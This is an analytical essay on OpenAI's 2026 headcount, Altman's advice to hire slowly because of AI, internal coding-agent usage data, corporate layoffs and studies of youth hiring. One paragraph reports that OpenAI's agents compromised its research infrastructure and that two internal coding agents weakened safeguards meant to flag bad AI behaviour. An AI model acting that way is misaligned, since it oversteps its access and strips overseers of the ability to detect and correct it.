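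Eleven departures barely change a headcount of 4,500, but they indicate which work OpenAI was giving up. According to 智东西, OpenAI had downgraded or closed projects in video, hardware and science, which its managers regarded as side tasks, and moved resources toward business customers. Closing a project reduces the need to recruit, because its staff can fill jobs elsewhere, and frees up money for other kinds of staff. OpenAI could therefore have been shrinking some teams and expanding others while its total headcount still rose.

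In August, Dresser left after less than a year as head of revenue. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Hires New Chief Revenue Officer After Less Than a Year* (2026) names Dali Rajic, president of the cybersecurity company Wiz, as the replacement. Lightcap, who had already stepped down as chief operating officer to lead a new joint venture selling to businesses, announced his departure the same week. Axios attributes these changes more to strategy than to the usual movement of talent between AI companies. OpenAI replaced its revenue chief immediately, which suggests it wasn't retreating from sales.

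Then the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes this as part of a restructuring. OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Neither the report nor OpenAI's response was about the size of the workforce. Breaking up a team doesn't necessarily mean dismissing its members, although companies often use "streamlining" to mean job cuts.

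OpenAI fired three employees around the start of October for reasons unrelated to costs, the only dismissals that drew much attention in the autumn. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, while they said it had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. No established news outlet seems to have reported a hiring freeze or large layoffs at OpenAI by early December. On December 6, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that the company wanted its staff to put short-term revenue ahead of gaining more users. That could lead OpenAI to recruit more salespeople, or to cut jobs that won't bring in money soon.

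### The missing headcount for late 2026

The July figure of roughly 4,500 is the most recent for the whole company, and it is oddly low. If OpenAI had been adding people evenly since March 21, it would have had about 5,900 by July 16. Heavier hiring late in the year could explain some of that gap, but not a shortfall of 1,400 people with no growth at all.

The most likely explanation is that Palazzolo updated the chart of executives and left the old headcount beside it. The chart is meant to show who runs OpenAI, and that had changed a good deal since March. But The Information raised the figure between November and March, so someone there revises it at least occasionally. If the July figure was accurate, OpenAI had almost stopped growing for four months, and Altman's forecast was right after all.

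It seems unlikely that OpenAI quietly abandoned its plan to add 3,500 people, since it leased a bigger office in Dublin and kept some 750 jobs open. But this evidence only rules out a halt in hiring. OpenAI could have 8,000 employees by December, or it could have 6,000, which would mean it had added about 2,000 in 2026, slightly fewer than in 2025. Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States normally disclose how many people they employ, so OpenAI's filing should give the actual headcount once it becomes public.

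### Reconciling the remark with the plan

OpenAI may have changed its plans between January and March, and it had good reasons to. The $110 billion of investment announced in February meant it could afford more staff. According to TechSpot, Anthropic had been adding about $1 billion a week to its annualized revenue since January, so the competition for business customers looked much tougher in March than it had at the town hall. Simo told staff that month to drop "side quests" and make ChatGPT and Codex more useful for work. Catching up with Anthropic would take more salespeople and technical specialists, even if AI made OpenAI's engineers faster.

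The main problem with this explanation is that some of the plan, which included a lease and thousands of jobs, probably already existed when Altman spoke. He may not have had its numbers in mind, or he may have expected to scale it back.

Another possibility is that 8,000 was the reduced figure, and that OpenAI had earlier meant to hire even more people. This is consistent with what Altman said, but the earlier target would have to have been enormous for the cut to be dramatic. If OpenAI had repeated its 2025 growth of about 120%, it would have ended 2026 with about 8,800 people, and cutting that to 8,000 would reduce the number of people added by only a sixth. If the earlier target had been 12,000, the cut would have halved the number of people added, but OpenAI would have been planning to triple its staff in a year, and nobody has reported such a target.

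Altman could also have been thinking mainly of engineers, since programming was the only work he described. The emphasis on sales and technical ambassadors in March fits this well. But the Financial Times listed engineering and research among the departments that would grow, and the Dublin expansion includes engineers too. At most, OpenAI could have been adding engineers more slowly than other staff. Checking that would require headcounts by department, which OpenAI hasn't published.

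Alternatively, the remark may never have become policy. No reporter has found a memo, a lower hiring target or a manager who lost open positions because of it. Altman may have sincerely believed that OpenAI should stay small while department heads with customers waiting kept asking for more people. This is hard to distinguish from a change of plan, because OpenAI ends up recruiting quickly in both cases. The available headcounts are too rough to show whether anyone had started to slow hiring in February, which would separate the two explanations.

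OpenAI is more likely to have changed its plan, or never to have put Altman's intended slowdown into practice, than to have had an undisclosed larger target or limited the hiring of engineers alone. The first two explanations fit the reported numbers without further assumptions, and the pressure to win business customers gives OpenAI a clear motive for hiring faster than Altman had said it would. Altman may still have been right that AI would let OpenAI do the same work with fewer people, but by March the company was planning to do much more work.

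## Whether AI let OpenAI do more with fewer people

Altman justified slower hiring with two claims, that AI would let each employee get more done and that OpenAI would therefore need fewer employees. OpenAI has since published two reports on how its research staff use AI, *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026). The reports and earlier data on Codex support the first claim much better than the second.

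### What OpenAI knew in January

When Altman spoke, OpenAI's engineers had taken up Codex but most of their colleagues hadn't. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) compares employees' use of Codex and ChatGPT by counting output tokens, the small pieces of text a model writes. Through August 2025, the average employee got less than 10% of their tokens from Codex. By December, the average engineer got most of theirs from it. But *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the OpenAI paper behind these figures, reports that Codex use in departments such as legal and recruiting was still "close to zero" in January.

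These percentages describe which AI tool people used, not how much of their work AI did. An engineer who asks ChatGPT one question a day and has Codex fix two bugs is mainly a Codex user, but may still write nearly all of their code by hand.

Researchers were further behind, and OpenAI's September report said that its median researcher used coding agents "only in modest amounts" at the start of 2026. The programmer Willison (2026) describes a chart of what that use would have cost at OpenAI's customer prices. The median stayed near $0 a day through February, then reached about $50 in April and $150 in June. Anthropic was in a similar position. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that Claude models led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in February.

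OpenAI's December 2025 system card (a safety and testing document) for its GPT-5.2-Codex model included a test based on the company's own pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Such a test can show that a model is able to do parts of an engineer's work, but not how much more a whole team would finish with the model's help.

The best-known outside evidence suggested that AI slowed programmers down. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a controlled trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or banned AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they believed it had saved 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The tools were much weaker than those OpenAI had by January 2026, and OpenAI's engineers probably had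 more practice using AI. Still, the trial is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much faster AI makes them.

METR published early results from a follow-up in February 2026, a month after the town hall. Programmers who had been in the first trial now took about 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thought the real gains were probably larger, because some programmers had refused to take part so they wouldn't have to work without AI, and others had held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for.

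So in January Altman had little evidence that AI had already made OpenAI's staff far more productive. His reason for slowing hiring makes more sense as a forecast, which is how he phrased it. At the same event, he said the gap between what models could do and what people were getting out of them was "huge and growing," according to Stellar Moments. He also predicted that by the end of 2026, a good idea and $100 to $1,000 of inference would be enough to create software that once took teams of people a year.

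### What agents could do by October

Agent use then grew very quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports from the November study that the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August and $2,400 by October, up 62% in a month. Emberson's Epoch AI analysis, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found the growth rate stated in its title. Part of the increase came from researchers switching to more expensive models, so useful work probably grew more slowly than the cost.

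The agents also got better at finishing tasks. OpenAI estimated that in October they completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs models for customers.

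For its September report, OpenAI produced similar estimates by having an AI agent review researchers' sessions and judge whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. It left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which could make the success rate look too high if those outcomes are more common on the tasks agents find hardest. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so the two reports' success rates may not be directly comparable.

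OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned not to delegate tasks the model would fail, the success rate would rise even with the same model. Knowing what to delegate would still save OpenAI time, but the models would have improved less than the rise in the success rate suggests.

Even an accurate success rate doesn't give the time saved, because a person has to explain each task and check the result. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent succeeds, $t$ the hours a person would have needed, and $c$ the hours spent on instructions and checking. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, the average saving per task is

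$$p \times t - c$$

Suppose the task would take three hours and $c$ is 45 minutes. A researcher who delegates ten such tasks would lose a little over half an hour at March's 23% success rate and save more than six hours at October's 46%. The 45 minutes is a guess, but the example shows how doubling the success rate could turn a small loss of time into a large saving.

The formula leaves out tasks that an agent finishes after a person steps in. OpenAI reported in September that a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

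### Agent time and what it costs

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labor. By October the average was 5.7 per researcher. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, which is not necessarily as much work as a person does in a day. The Rundown AI notes that the measure doesn't show how much useful research gets done, and that "researcher" includes people in support roles. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

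The money is easier to compare with a salary. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to

$$2{,}400 \times 250 = \$600{,}000 \text{ a year}$$

for the median researcher. At the 90th percentile, where use was worth $23,000 a day, the total is $5.75 million. These are list prices, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it costs to run the models for its own staff. The cost is presumably lower. But when compute is scarce, the chips that serve a researcher can't serve a paying customer, so the list price may be a fair guide to what OpenAI gives up.

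At that price, agents aren't obviously a cheap substitute for people. OpenAI's British employees cost it about $1 million each in cash in 2025, so AI for the median researcher adds about 60% to the cash cost of someone paid that much. That spending would have to raise the researcher's output by at least 60% to be better value than hiring more people on the same pay. Including stock awards makes the comparison more favorable to agents, since only employees receive them.

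### How much more each person gets done

OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of output per employee, but a survey in its November report gives a hint. It asked 101 people what they would give up for access to the best coding agents. The median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. If a team of six with agents is as good as a team of ten without them, each person with agents does the work of

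$$\frac{10}{6} \approx 1.67 \text{ people}$$

That is a large gain, but the question was hypothetical, and METR's first trial showed that programmers can badly overestimate how much AI helps them. People answering it might also imagine losing their least productive colleagues, in which case the gain would be smaller.

A gain of this size is believable even though agents are many times faster than people at some tasks. Let $s$ be the share of a job that agents speed up and $k$ how many times faster that part becomes. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

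$$\frac{1}{(1 - s) + s/k}$$

Altman's interview test implied that AI could make an engineer at least 240 times as fast on a well-chosen task. If such tasks made up half the job, the engineer would get just under twice as much work done overall, because the other half would take as long as before. OpenAI warned in September that the work AI can't do will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck.

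For researchers, that work includes deciding what to try. In interviews, OpenAI staff complained about agents' research judgment and "AI slop," and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an outside test from August 2026 that also found such research challenging for the best agents, though the paper calls its findings tentative. Agents may be getting better at this, since the same OpenAI interviewees said Codex had helped produce key insights for training the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

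METR's study of Anthropic provides outside support for a real gain from AI. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The study covered a different company and wasn't a controlled experiment, but researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI work in similar ways with tools of similar strength.

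Almost all the evidence about OpenAI comes from OpenAI, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* stresses. The company sells Codex, and Friar, its finance chief, was among those who reviewed the June paper. But OpenAI's August report on business customers found no statistically significant correlation between AI use and revenue per employee, a result Fortune (2026) found in a table on page 35. This suggests that heavy use of AI is a poor measure of what a company gains from it, though AI may still have had an effect, since revenue may take time to respond.

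### Why higher output didn't mean a smaller staff

If AI did raise output per person, the effect on headcount still depends on how much work OpenAI wanted done:

$$\text{staff needed} = \frac{\text{work wanted}}{\text{work per person}}$$

If each person does 1.5 times as much work, a company needs a third fewer people when the total amount of work stays the same, but twice as many when it triples.

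The second case resembles OpenAI's plan for 2026. The company probably had about 4,000 employees at the end of 2025 and reportedly wanted 8,000 a year later. If AI let each person do 1.5 times as much work, 8,000 people could do work that would otherwise take 12,000. Altman could truthfully say that OpenAI was doing more with fewer people than it would otherwise need, even while it doubled its staff.

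Revenue gives a rough idea of how much the work grew. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew roughly 2.5 times, from a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025 to about $50 billion in November 2026. If the work had grown by the same factor and each person did 1.5 times as much, OpenAI would have needed around 6,700 people. That is probably too high, since a million new ChatGPT subscribers don't require many new employees. But OpenAI could have stayed at 4,000 people only if it wanted no more than 50% more work done, in a year when it was trying to catch up with Anthropic among businesses.

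AI also affects how much work OpenAI wants done. If agents make experiments easier to run, researchers run more of them, which is an example within one company of the Jevons paradox that came up in the town hall's first question. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. Agents can't account for all of that increase, because the company also had more compute by then, but nothing suggests that researchers used their extra speed to run the same number of experiments with a smaller team.

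Technical support inside the research organization is perhaps the clearest example of AI taking over work from people. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failed experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped its sessions. According to OpenAI, that team now spends the time improving its systems in other ways.

Agents also created work for OpenAI's staff. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and shut down a service used for training while staff added restrictions. In October, it reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI. EconoTimes notes that the staff effort OpenAI classified as safety and alignment work grew by 77% from January through September. OpenAI attributed the increase partly to new hires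 and partly to the aftermath of the July incident.

### The jobs AI relieved least

Employees outside engineering and research started using agents later. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of AI output was only about 20% in early April, then rose to 75% within a month. The Financial Times reported the plan for 8,000 employees on March 21, before this increase, so the managers who drew it up would have seen what agents could do for programmers but very little of what they could do for contract lawyers.

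The increase varied by department. By June, the median researcher was generating 56 times as many tokens a month as in November 2025. The multiple was 32 in customer support, 27 in engineering and 13 in legal. Tokens are a poor measure of work, because an agent can generate thousands of them testing a program that a chatbot would have written in one reply. But the ranking suggests that agents had changed legal work less than research.

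OpenAI found that more than a quarter of the work that employees in business departments did with Codex was engineering or coding, which isn't their usual work. A salesperson who can build a tool to analyze customer data no longer has to wait for an engineer. That saves the engineer's time and makes the salesperson more useful, but it doesn't speed up work such as negotiating with a bank.

At the town hall, Altman had explained why selling would be hard to automate. He recalled that startup founders always expected building the product to be the hard part, but getting anyone to care was harder. He said AI had widened that difference, and that although it could do some sales and marketing, people's attention would stay scarce however cheap software became.

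This applies especially to the "technical ambassadors" OpenAI was recruiting in March, because their pace depends on each customer's managers, security rules and old software. Johnston and colleagues cite research in which programmers made large gains on individual tasks but smaller gains in finished products, because later steps still needed people. Even if Codex halves the time OpenAI takes to release a product, someone still has to persuade each large customer to buy it and get it working there.

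## The warning against hiring fast and then laying people off

Altman advised companies, including his own, to hire slowly now to avoid layoffs once AI could do more of the work. By March OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its staff, so the advice probably suits other companies better. An insurer that handles about the same number of policies every year has much less use for extra output than OpenAI does. If AI makes the insurer's employees more productive, the company will eventually want fewer of them.

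### Shrinking without layoffs

If attrition removes a share $a$ of the staff each year and the company hires nobody, a headcount of $N$ becomes

$$N \times (1 - a)^t$$

after $t$ years. Take a company with 1,000 employees and attrition of 10% a year that will need only 700 people three years from now. If it stops hiring today, it will have 729 people by then, and it will reach 700 about five months later without laying anyone off.

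Suppose the company instead grows quickly to 1,300 people before it stops hiring. After three years it will have about 948, so it must lay off about 250 to reach 700. Attrition removes only about 80 of the 300 extra people in that time.

But Altman recommended hiring more slowly, and a company that keeps hiring shrinks much less than one that stops. If the company with 1,000 employees hires 50 people a year, half the number it loses at first, it will have about 865 after three years. It would still have to lay off 165 people, fewer than 250 but enough to require the uncomfortable conversation.

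Attrition also happens in jobs the company doesn't want to cut. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 employees work in customer support and AI will reduce the number needed there to 100. After three years of attrition, about 292 support staff remain, and the company has also lost more than a quarter of its engineers and salespeople, whom it still needs. It can retrain some of the support staff, but probably not all.

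### What the argument assumes

The advice makes sense only if the company will need fewer people. Genre and Parpais report that French firms expected AI to moderately reduce employment over the next three years, based on a survey of some 7,000 companies in early 2026. But a moderate fall is a weak reason to hire slowly in advance. If the company with 1,000 employees will need 5% fewer people, it can hire normally until that happens, then leave half of one year's vacancies unfilled.

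The company also has to know roughly when it will need fewer people. If it needs only 700 after one year instead of three, it will still have 900 and must lay off 200, even though it stopped hiring immediately. If the drop is six years away, it can replace everyone who leaves for another two and a half years and still reach 700 in time. Altman's advice is hard to apply because he did not say when AI would reduce the need for staff.

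Finally, the company must be able to manage with fewer people while it waits, which is harder for a company with customers it can't serve than for one with slack. If a new employee costs $150,000 a year and brings in $200,000, the company gains $150,000 over three years, or $75,000 after paying $75,000 in severance. So hiring fast and laying people off later can be more profitable than waiting, at least if the layoffs don't drive away the employees the company wants to keep.

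Someone who is laid off after three years may still be better off than if they had never had the job, because they have had three years of pay and experience. Being hired and then laid off is worse for someone who left a secure position or moved across the country to take the job, particularly if the company already suspected that it wouldn't last.

### Shopify, Klarna and Block

Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online shops, came closest to the policy Altman described. In April 2025 its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, published a memo saying teams must show why AI can't do a job before they ask for more people. Shopify had already been through the cycle Altman warned about, for reasons unrelated to AI. It expanded during the pandemic boom in online shopping, then cut about 10% of its staff in 2022 and another 20% in 2023.

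Shopify's revenue grew by about 30% in 2025 without a matching increase in staff. But it is hard to know how much the rule changed, because headcount had already fallen from about 8,300 at the end of 2023 to 8,100 a year later, before the memo. After two rounds of layoffs, Shopify's managers would probably have been careful about hiring anyway.

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, went further and stopped hiring. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in December 2024 that the company had stopped about a year earlier and had since shrunk from 4,500 employees to 3,500. He said people stay at a technology company for about five years, so around 20% leave each year. If 10% had left each year, the same reduction would have taken more than two years.

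Klarna went too far in using AI for customer service. In early 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered, and it began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. The reversal was limited, since Klarna's total headcount kept falling, to around 3,000 by late 2025. Outside contractors also did much of its customer service, and the headcount figures exclude them.

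Klarna's experience supports part of Altman's argument, because its workforce shrank mostly through attrition after it stopped hiring. It also shows the opposite risk. A company that overestimates AI has to recruit and train people again, and its customers get worse service in the meantime.

Block, the company behind Square and Cash App, did what Altman hoped companies would avoid. On February 26, 2026, a month after the town hall, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, shrinking from over 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Dorsey said the business was strong and that AI tools had changed what it takes to run a company. With 10% annual attrition and no hiring, a company would need almost five years to shrink that much.

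Dorsey had considered cutting gradually but rejected the idea because repeated rounds of cuts damage morale and trust. That is a reasonable objection to gradual layoffs, but it applies less to a hiring slowdown, which doesn't make employees wonder whether they will be next. Block's share price jumped after the announcement. Investors would have welcomed lower costs whether or not AI could do the work, so the jump is poor evidence that Block could manage with 6,000 people.

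Block had also grown very fast, from under 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 to more than 12,000 at the end of 2022. If it had hired fewer people, it would have had fewer to lay off, which fits Altman's advice. But Block did most of that hiring before ChatGPT came out, so it could hardly have planned for what AI would do.

### The cost to people looking for work

The main objection to Altman's advice is that slow hiring shifts the harm from employees to job seekers, who stay unemployed or take worse jobs when a company leaves positions unfilled. Laid-off employees get severance and have colleagues who notice they are gone, but nobody at the company ever meets these job seekers. Young people are the most exposed because they have no job to keep.

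The American job market was already weak for newcomers when Altman spoke, as Business Insider noted in its report. According to official figures published that month, employers added only 50,000 jobs in December 2025, and unemployment was 4.4%. Unemployment can be that low while graduates struggle to find work if companies keep their staff but hire few people. Tangermann also mentioned that businesses were curbing their hiring, often citing heavy investments in AI. That reason differs from Altman's, because a company can spend so much on AI that it can't afford more staff, even if the AI hasn't replaced anyone.

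Later studies support the idea that the change is happening through hiring. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report on entry-level office work. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the report estimates that the United States would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if employment had continued its 2005–2019 trend. It has about 31.9 million, 1.5 million fewer.

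White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

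The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the assumption that the old trend would have continued without AI. The researchers also point to higher interest rates and to companies reversing their pandemic hiring. Comparing similar workers in different jobs gives better evidence, because interest rates and the wider economy affect both groups, though not always equally.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) made that comparison with records from ADP, a large American payroll company. The study followed the same set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, then divided the ranking into five groups.

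Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, employment in them would have risen by 10% as well, so the shortfall is

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

By the same measure it was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

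Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9% at these firms, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline, so the 19% is not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Many may have found work, but in jobs they wouldn't have chosen. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, supports this. Among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries.

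Brynjolfsson and colleagues also checked whether companies were laying off young workers or failing to hire them. The rate at which young people left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in the jobs AI affects most as in those it affects least, so the gap came from hiring. The same pattern would appear if many companies had followed Altman's advice, but it began long before he gave that advice.

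### Why attrition falls when everyone hires slowly

*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that France's central bank published in October 2026, found something similar among young people in France. It combined administrative records of people starting and leaving permanent jobs, from January 2019 to March 2026, with a survey of how companies use AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that among people aged 21 to 29, permanent hires in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 28% between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. The exposed occupations were making about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year.

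Young people were also leaving permanent jobs less often. Contract endings fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Bergeaud and colleagues found that firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. Because fewer people were leaving, companies changed less in size than the fall in hiring would suggest.

This is a problem for Altman's argument, which treats attrition as something a company can count on. People usually quit because they have found another job. If one company hires slowly, its employees can still leave for its competitors, but if every company does, they have fewer places to go. Suppose attrition at the company with 1,000 employees drops by 23%, from 10% a year to 7.7%. After three years without hiring it will have

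$$1{,}000 \times 0.923^3 \approx 786$$

people instead of 729, and will have to lay off 86 to reach 700, or wait another year and a half. The French figure covers only young workers, and contract endings include dismissals, so the calculation is only illustrative. But departures have also fallen in the United States, at every age and level of exposure to AI, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The advice therefore works best for a company whose competitors ignore it.

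A company could reduce the harm to young people by slowing its hiring of experienced staff instead. Shopify planned to take on about 1,000 interns in 2025, the year of Lütke's memo, partly because its managers thought young people would be quick to use AI. Interns cost less than senior engineers and give the company people to promote later. But internships are temporary, and a company that wants fewer staff will eventually have to turn many of its interns away.

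### How much of the decline is due to AI

The best reply to the objection is that AI may not have caused most of the fall in youth hiring. In that case, young people would have trouble finding work even if no company had slowed hiring in anticipation of AI.

Statistics Canada has the strongest evidence for this view. It found "no broad evidence" that AI had led to substantial falls in hiring or increases in departures since November 2022, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The study used labor force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 from January 2006 to August 2026. Between the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months before August 2026, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people.

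If AI were the main cause, the second group should have done worse. The three countries' figures look like this, with the Canadian rates converted to percentage changes:

| Study | What it measured | Jobs more exposed to AI | Jobs less exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US employment, ages 22–25 | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | French permanent hires, ages 21–29 | Down 28% | Down 7.5% |
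| Statistics Canada, reported by CityNews | Canadian hiring rate, ages 15–29 | Down about 6% | Down about 18% |

Tahsin Mehdi, who worked on the Canadian study, said tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth had also affected the labor market, which makes AI's effect hard to isolate. Hiring in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5% to 1.9%. But it had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so Mehdi thinks companies may simply have hired too many programmers during the pandemic.

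The countries may really differ, but the type of data probably matters too. The ADP records overrepresent large firms and occupations that are highly exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is larger in their sample than in American national surveys, so a survey like Canada's might also show a smaller effect in the United States. The Canadian age group is also wider and includes 16-year-olds with summer jobs, whose job prospects depend little on whether banks are hiring junior analysts.

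Education is the most serious problem for the American study. Jobs exposed to AI tend to require a degree, so a weak market for graduates would look like an effect of AI. Without adjustments, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8, an estimate uncertain enough that the true gap could be zero.

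This adjustment could remove too much. Language models are good at the kind of written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach, so education may be how AI affects these jobs rather than a separate cause. The researchers can't tell from these data which explanation is right. Some differences between exposed and unexposed jobs also appeared before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic.

Remote work and interest rates explain the American gap less well. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, describes research suggesting that working from home makes companies less willing to hire young people, which is plausible because beginners learn a lot by sitting near someone experienced. Allowing for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15. Allowing for interest rates barely changes it, and the gap continued to widen long after rates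 peaked.

The best evidence that AI matters is that the decline varied with how people use AI at work. Using data on how people use Anthropic's Claude models, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that youth employment fell in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, but did not show the same pattern where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. A weak market for graduates or high interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that difference. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

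Even so, the researchers call their results descriptive. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the paper, they write that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, says studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment because too little time has passed and companies still make only modest use of AI.

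AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some office jobs, but nobody has measured well by how much. The objection to Altman's advice holds even if AI isn't the main reason young people are struggling to find work. If the cause is tariffs or interest rates, a company that hires fewer young people as a precaution still makes things worse. His advice would then hurt them most when the job market is already hard for them, as it was when he gave it.

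Governments could help people whom companies don't hire. Irwin and Brown describe an essay by Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, who wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Sperling prefers this to relying on cash payments because more job openings give workers more bargaining power. The openings would also give people somewhere to go if they quit, which would help restore the attrition that Altman's advice depends on.

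### AI washing

Companies also have reasons to exaggerate AI's part in their job cuts. An executive who credits AI sounds ahead of the competition and avoids admitting the mistake of hiring too many people.

At a summit in India in February 2026, less than a month after the town hall, Altman said that some companies were "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He said that AI was also really displacing people in some jobs. He didn't know the proportions, but he expected the real effect to become more noticeable over the next few years.

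This was fairly candid of Altman, because OpenAI benefits when people believe that its products can do an employee's work. But if the public blames AI for every large layoff, OpenAI can expect more hostility and stricter laws, so Altman also has an interest in saying that some of the blame is misplaced.

Block's layoffs, announced a week later, show how hard the charge is to settle. The company's headcount had tripled in three years, which suggests that it had people to spare without AI. Dorsey has accepted that Block overhired during the pandemic, though he maintains that it had corrected this by 2024. AI tools had also improved a lot by early 2026, so he may have been right that Block could do the same work with far fewer people. Overhiring and AI could both have contributed, and only Block's managers could say how many of the 4,000 jobs they would have cut without AI.

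Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, counted about 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 that employers attributed to AI. That was under 5% of the roughly 1.2 million cuts announced that year. AI washing, in which companies blame AI for cuts made for other reasons, would make the true number lower, but some companies may have kept quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity, which would make it higher.

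If AI really replaced the people a company laid off, outsiders should see that the cuts fell mainly on jobs AI can do, that the company was already using AI in those jobs, and that it didn't need to refill them soon afterward. Klarna partly fails the last test because it returned to human customer service, even though its AI assistant was doing a large amount of work. Payroll records also help because they show whom a company employed, whatever its executives said about AI. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in such records remains when they leave out technology firms, where AI washing would be most tempting.

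A hiring slowdown is easier to attribute to AI than a layoff. When Block cut 4,000 jobs, the number was public. A company that says it will hire fewer people because of AI rarely reveals how many it would have hired otherwise, so nobody can count the jobs that AI supposedly replaced. Tangermann in effect accused OpenAI of wrongly attributing its slowdown to AI when he suggested that money was behind it, although his article doesn't use the term.

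## The prediction that AI will be massively deflationary

At the same town hall where he gave individual companies advice on hiring, Altman predicted that AI would greatly lower prices across the whole economy. Hiring and prices are connected because most things can become much cheaper only if they take fewer hours of paid work.

### What Altman predicted

Asked whether AI could "solve economic gaps that have existed for decades," Altman answered that AI is "going to be massively deflationary," as Tangermann reports in *Sam Altman Says AI Will Cause Massive Deflation*. He expected things to get "radically cheaper" because of AI doing "work you can do in front of a computer," and soon because of robots too.

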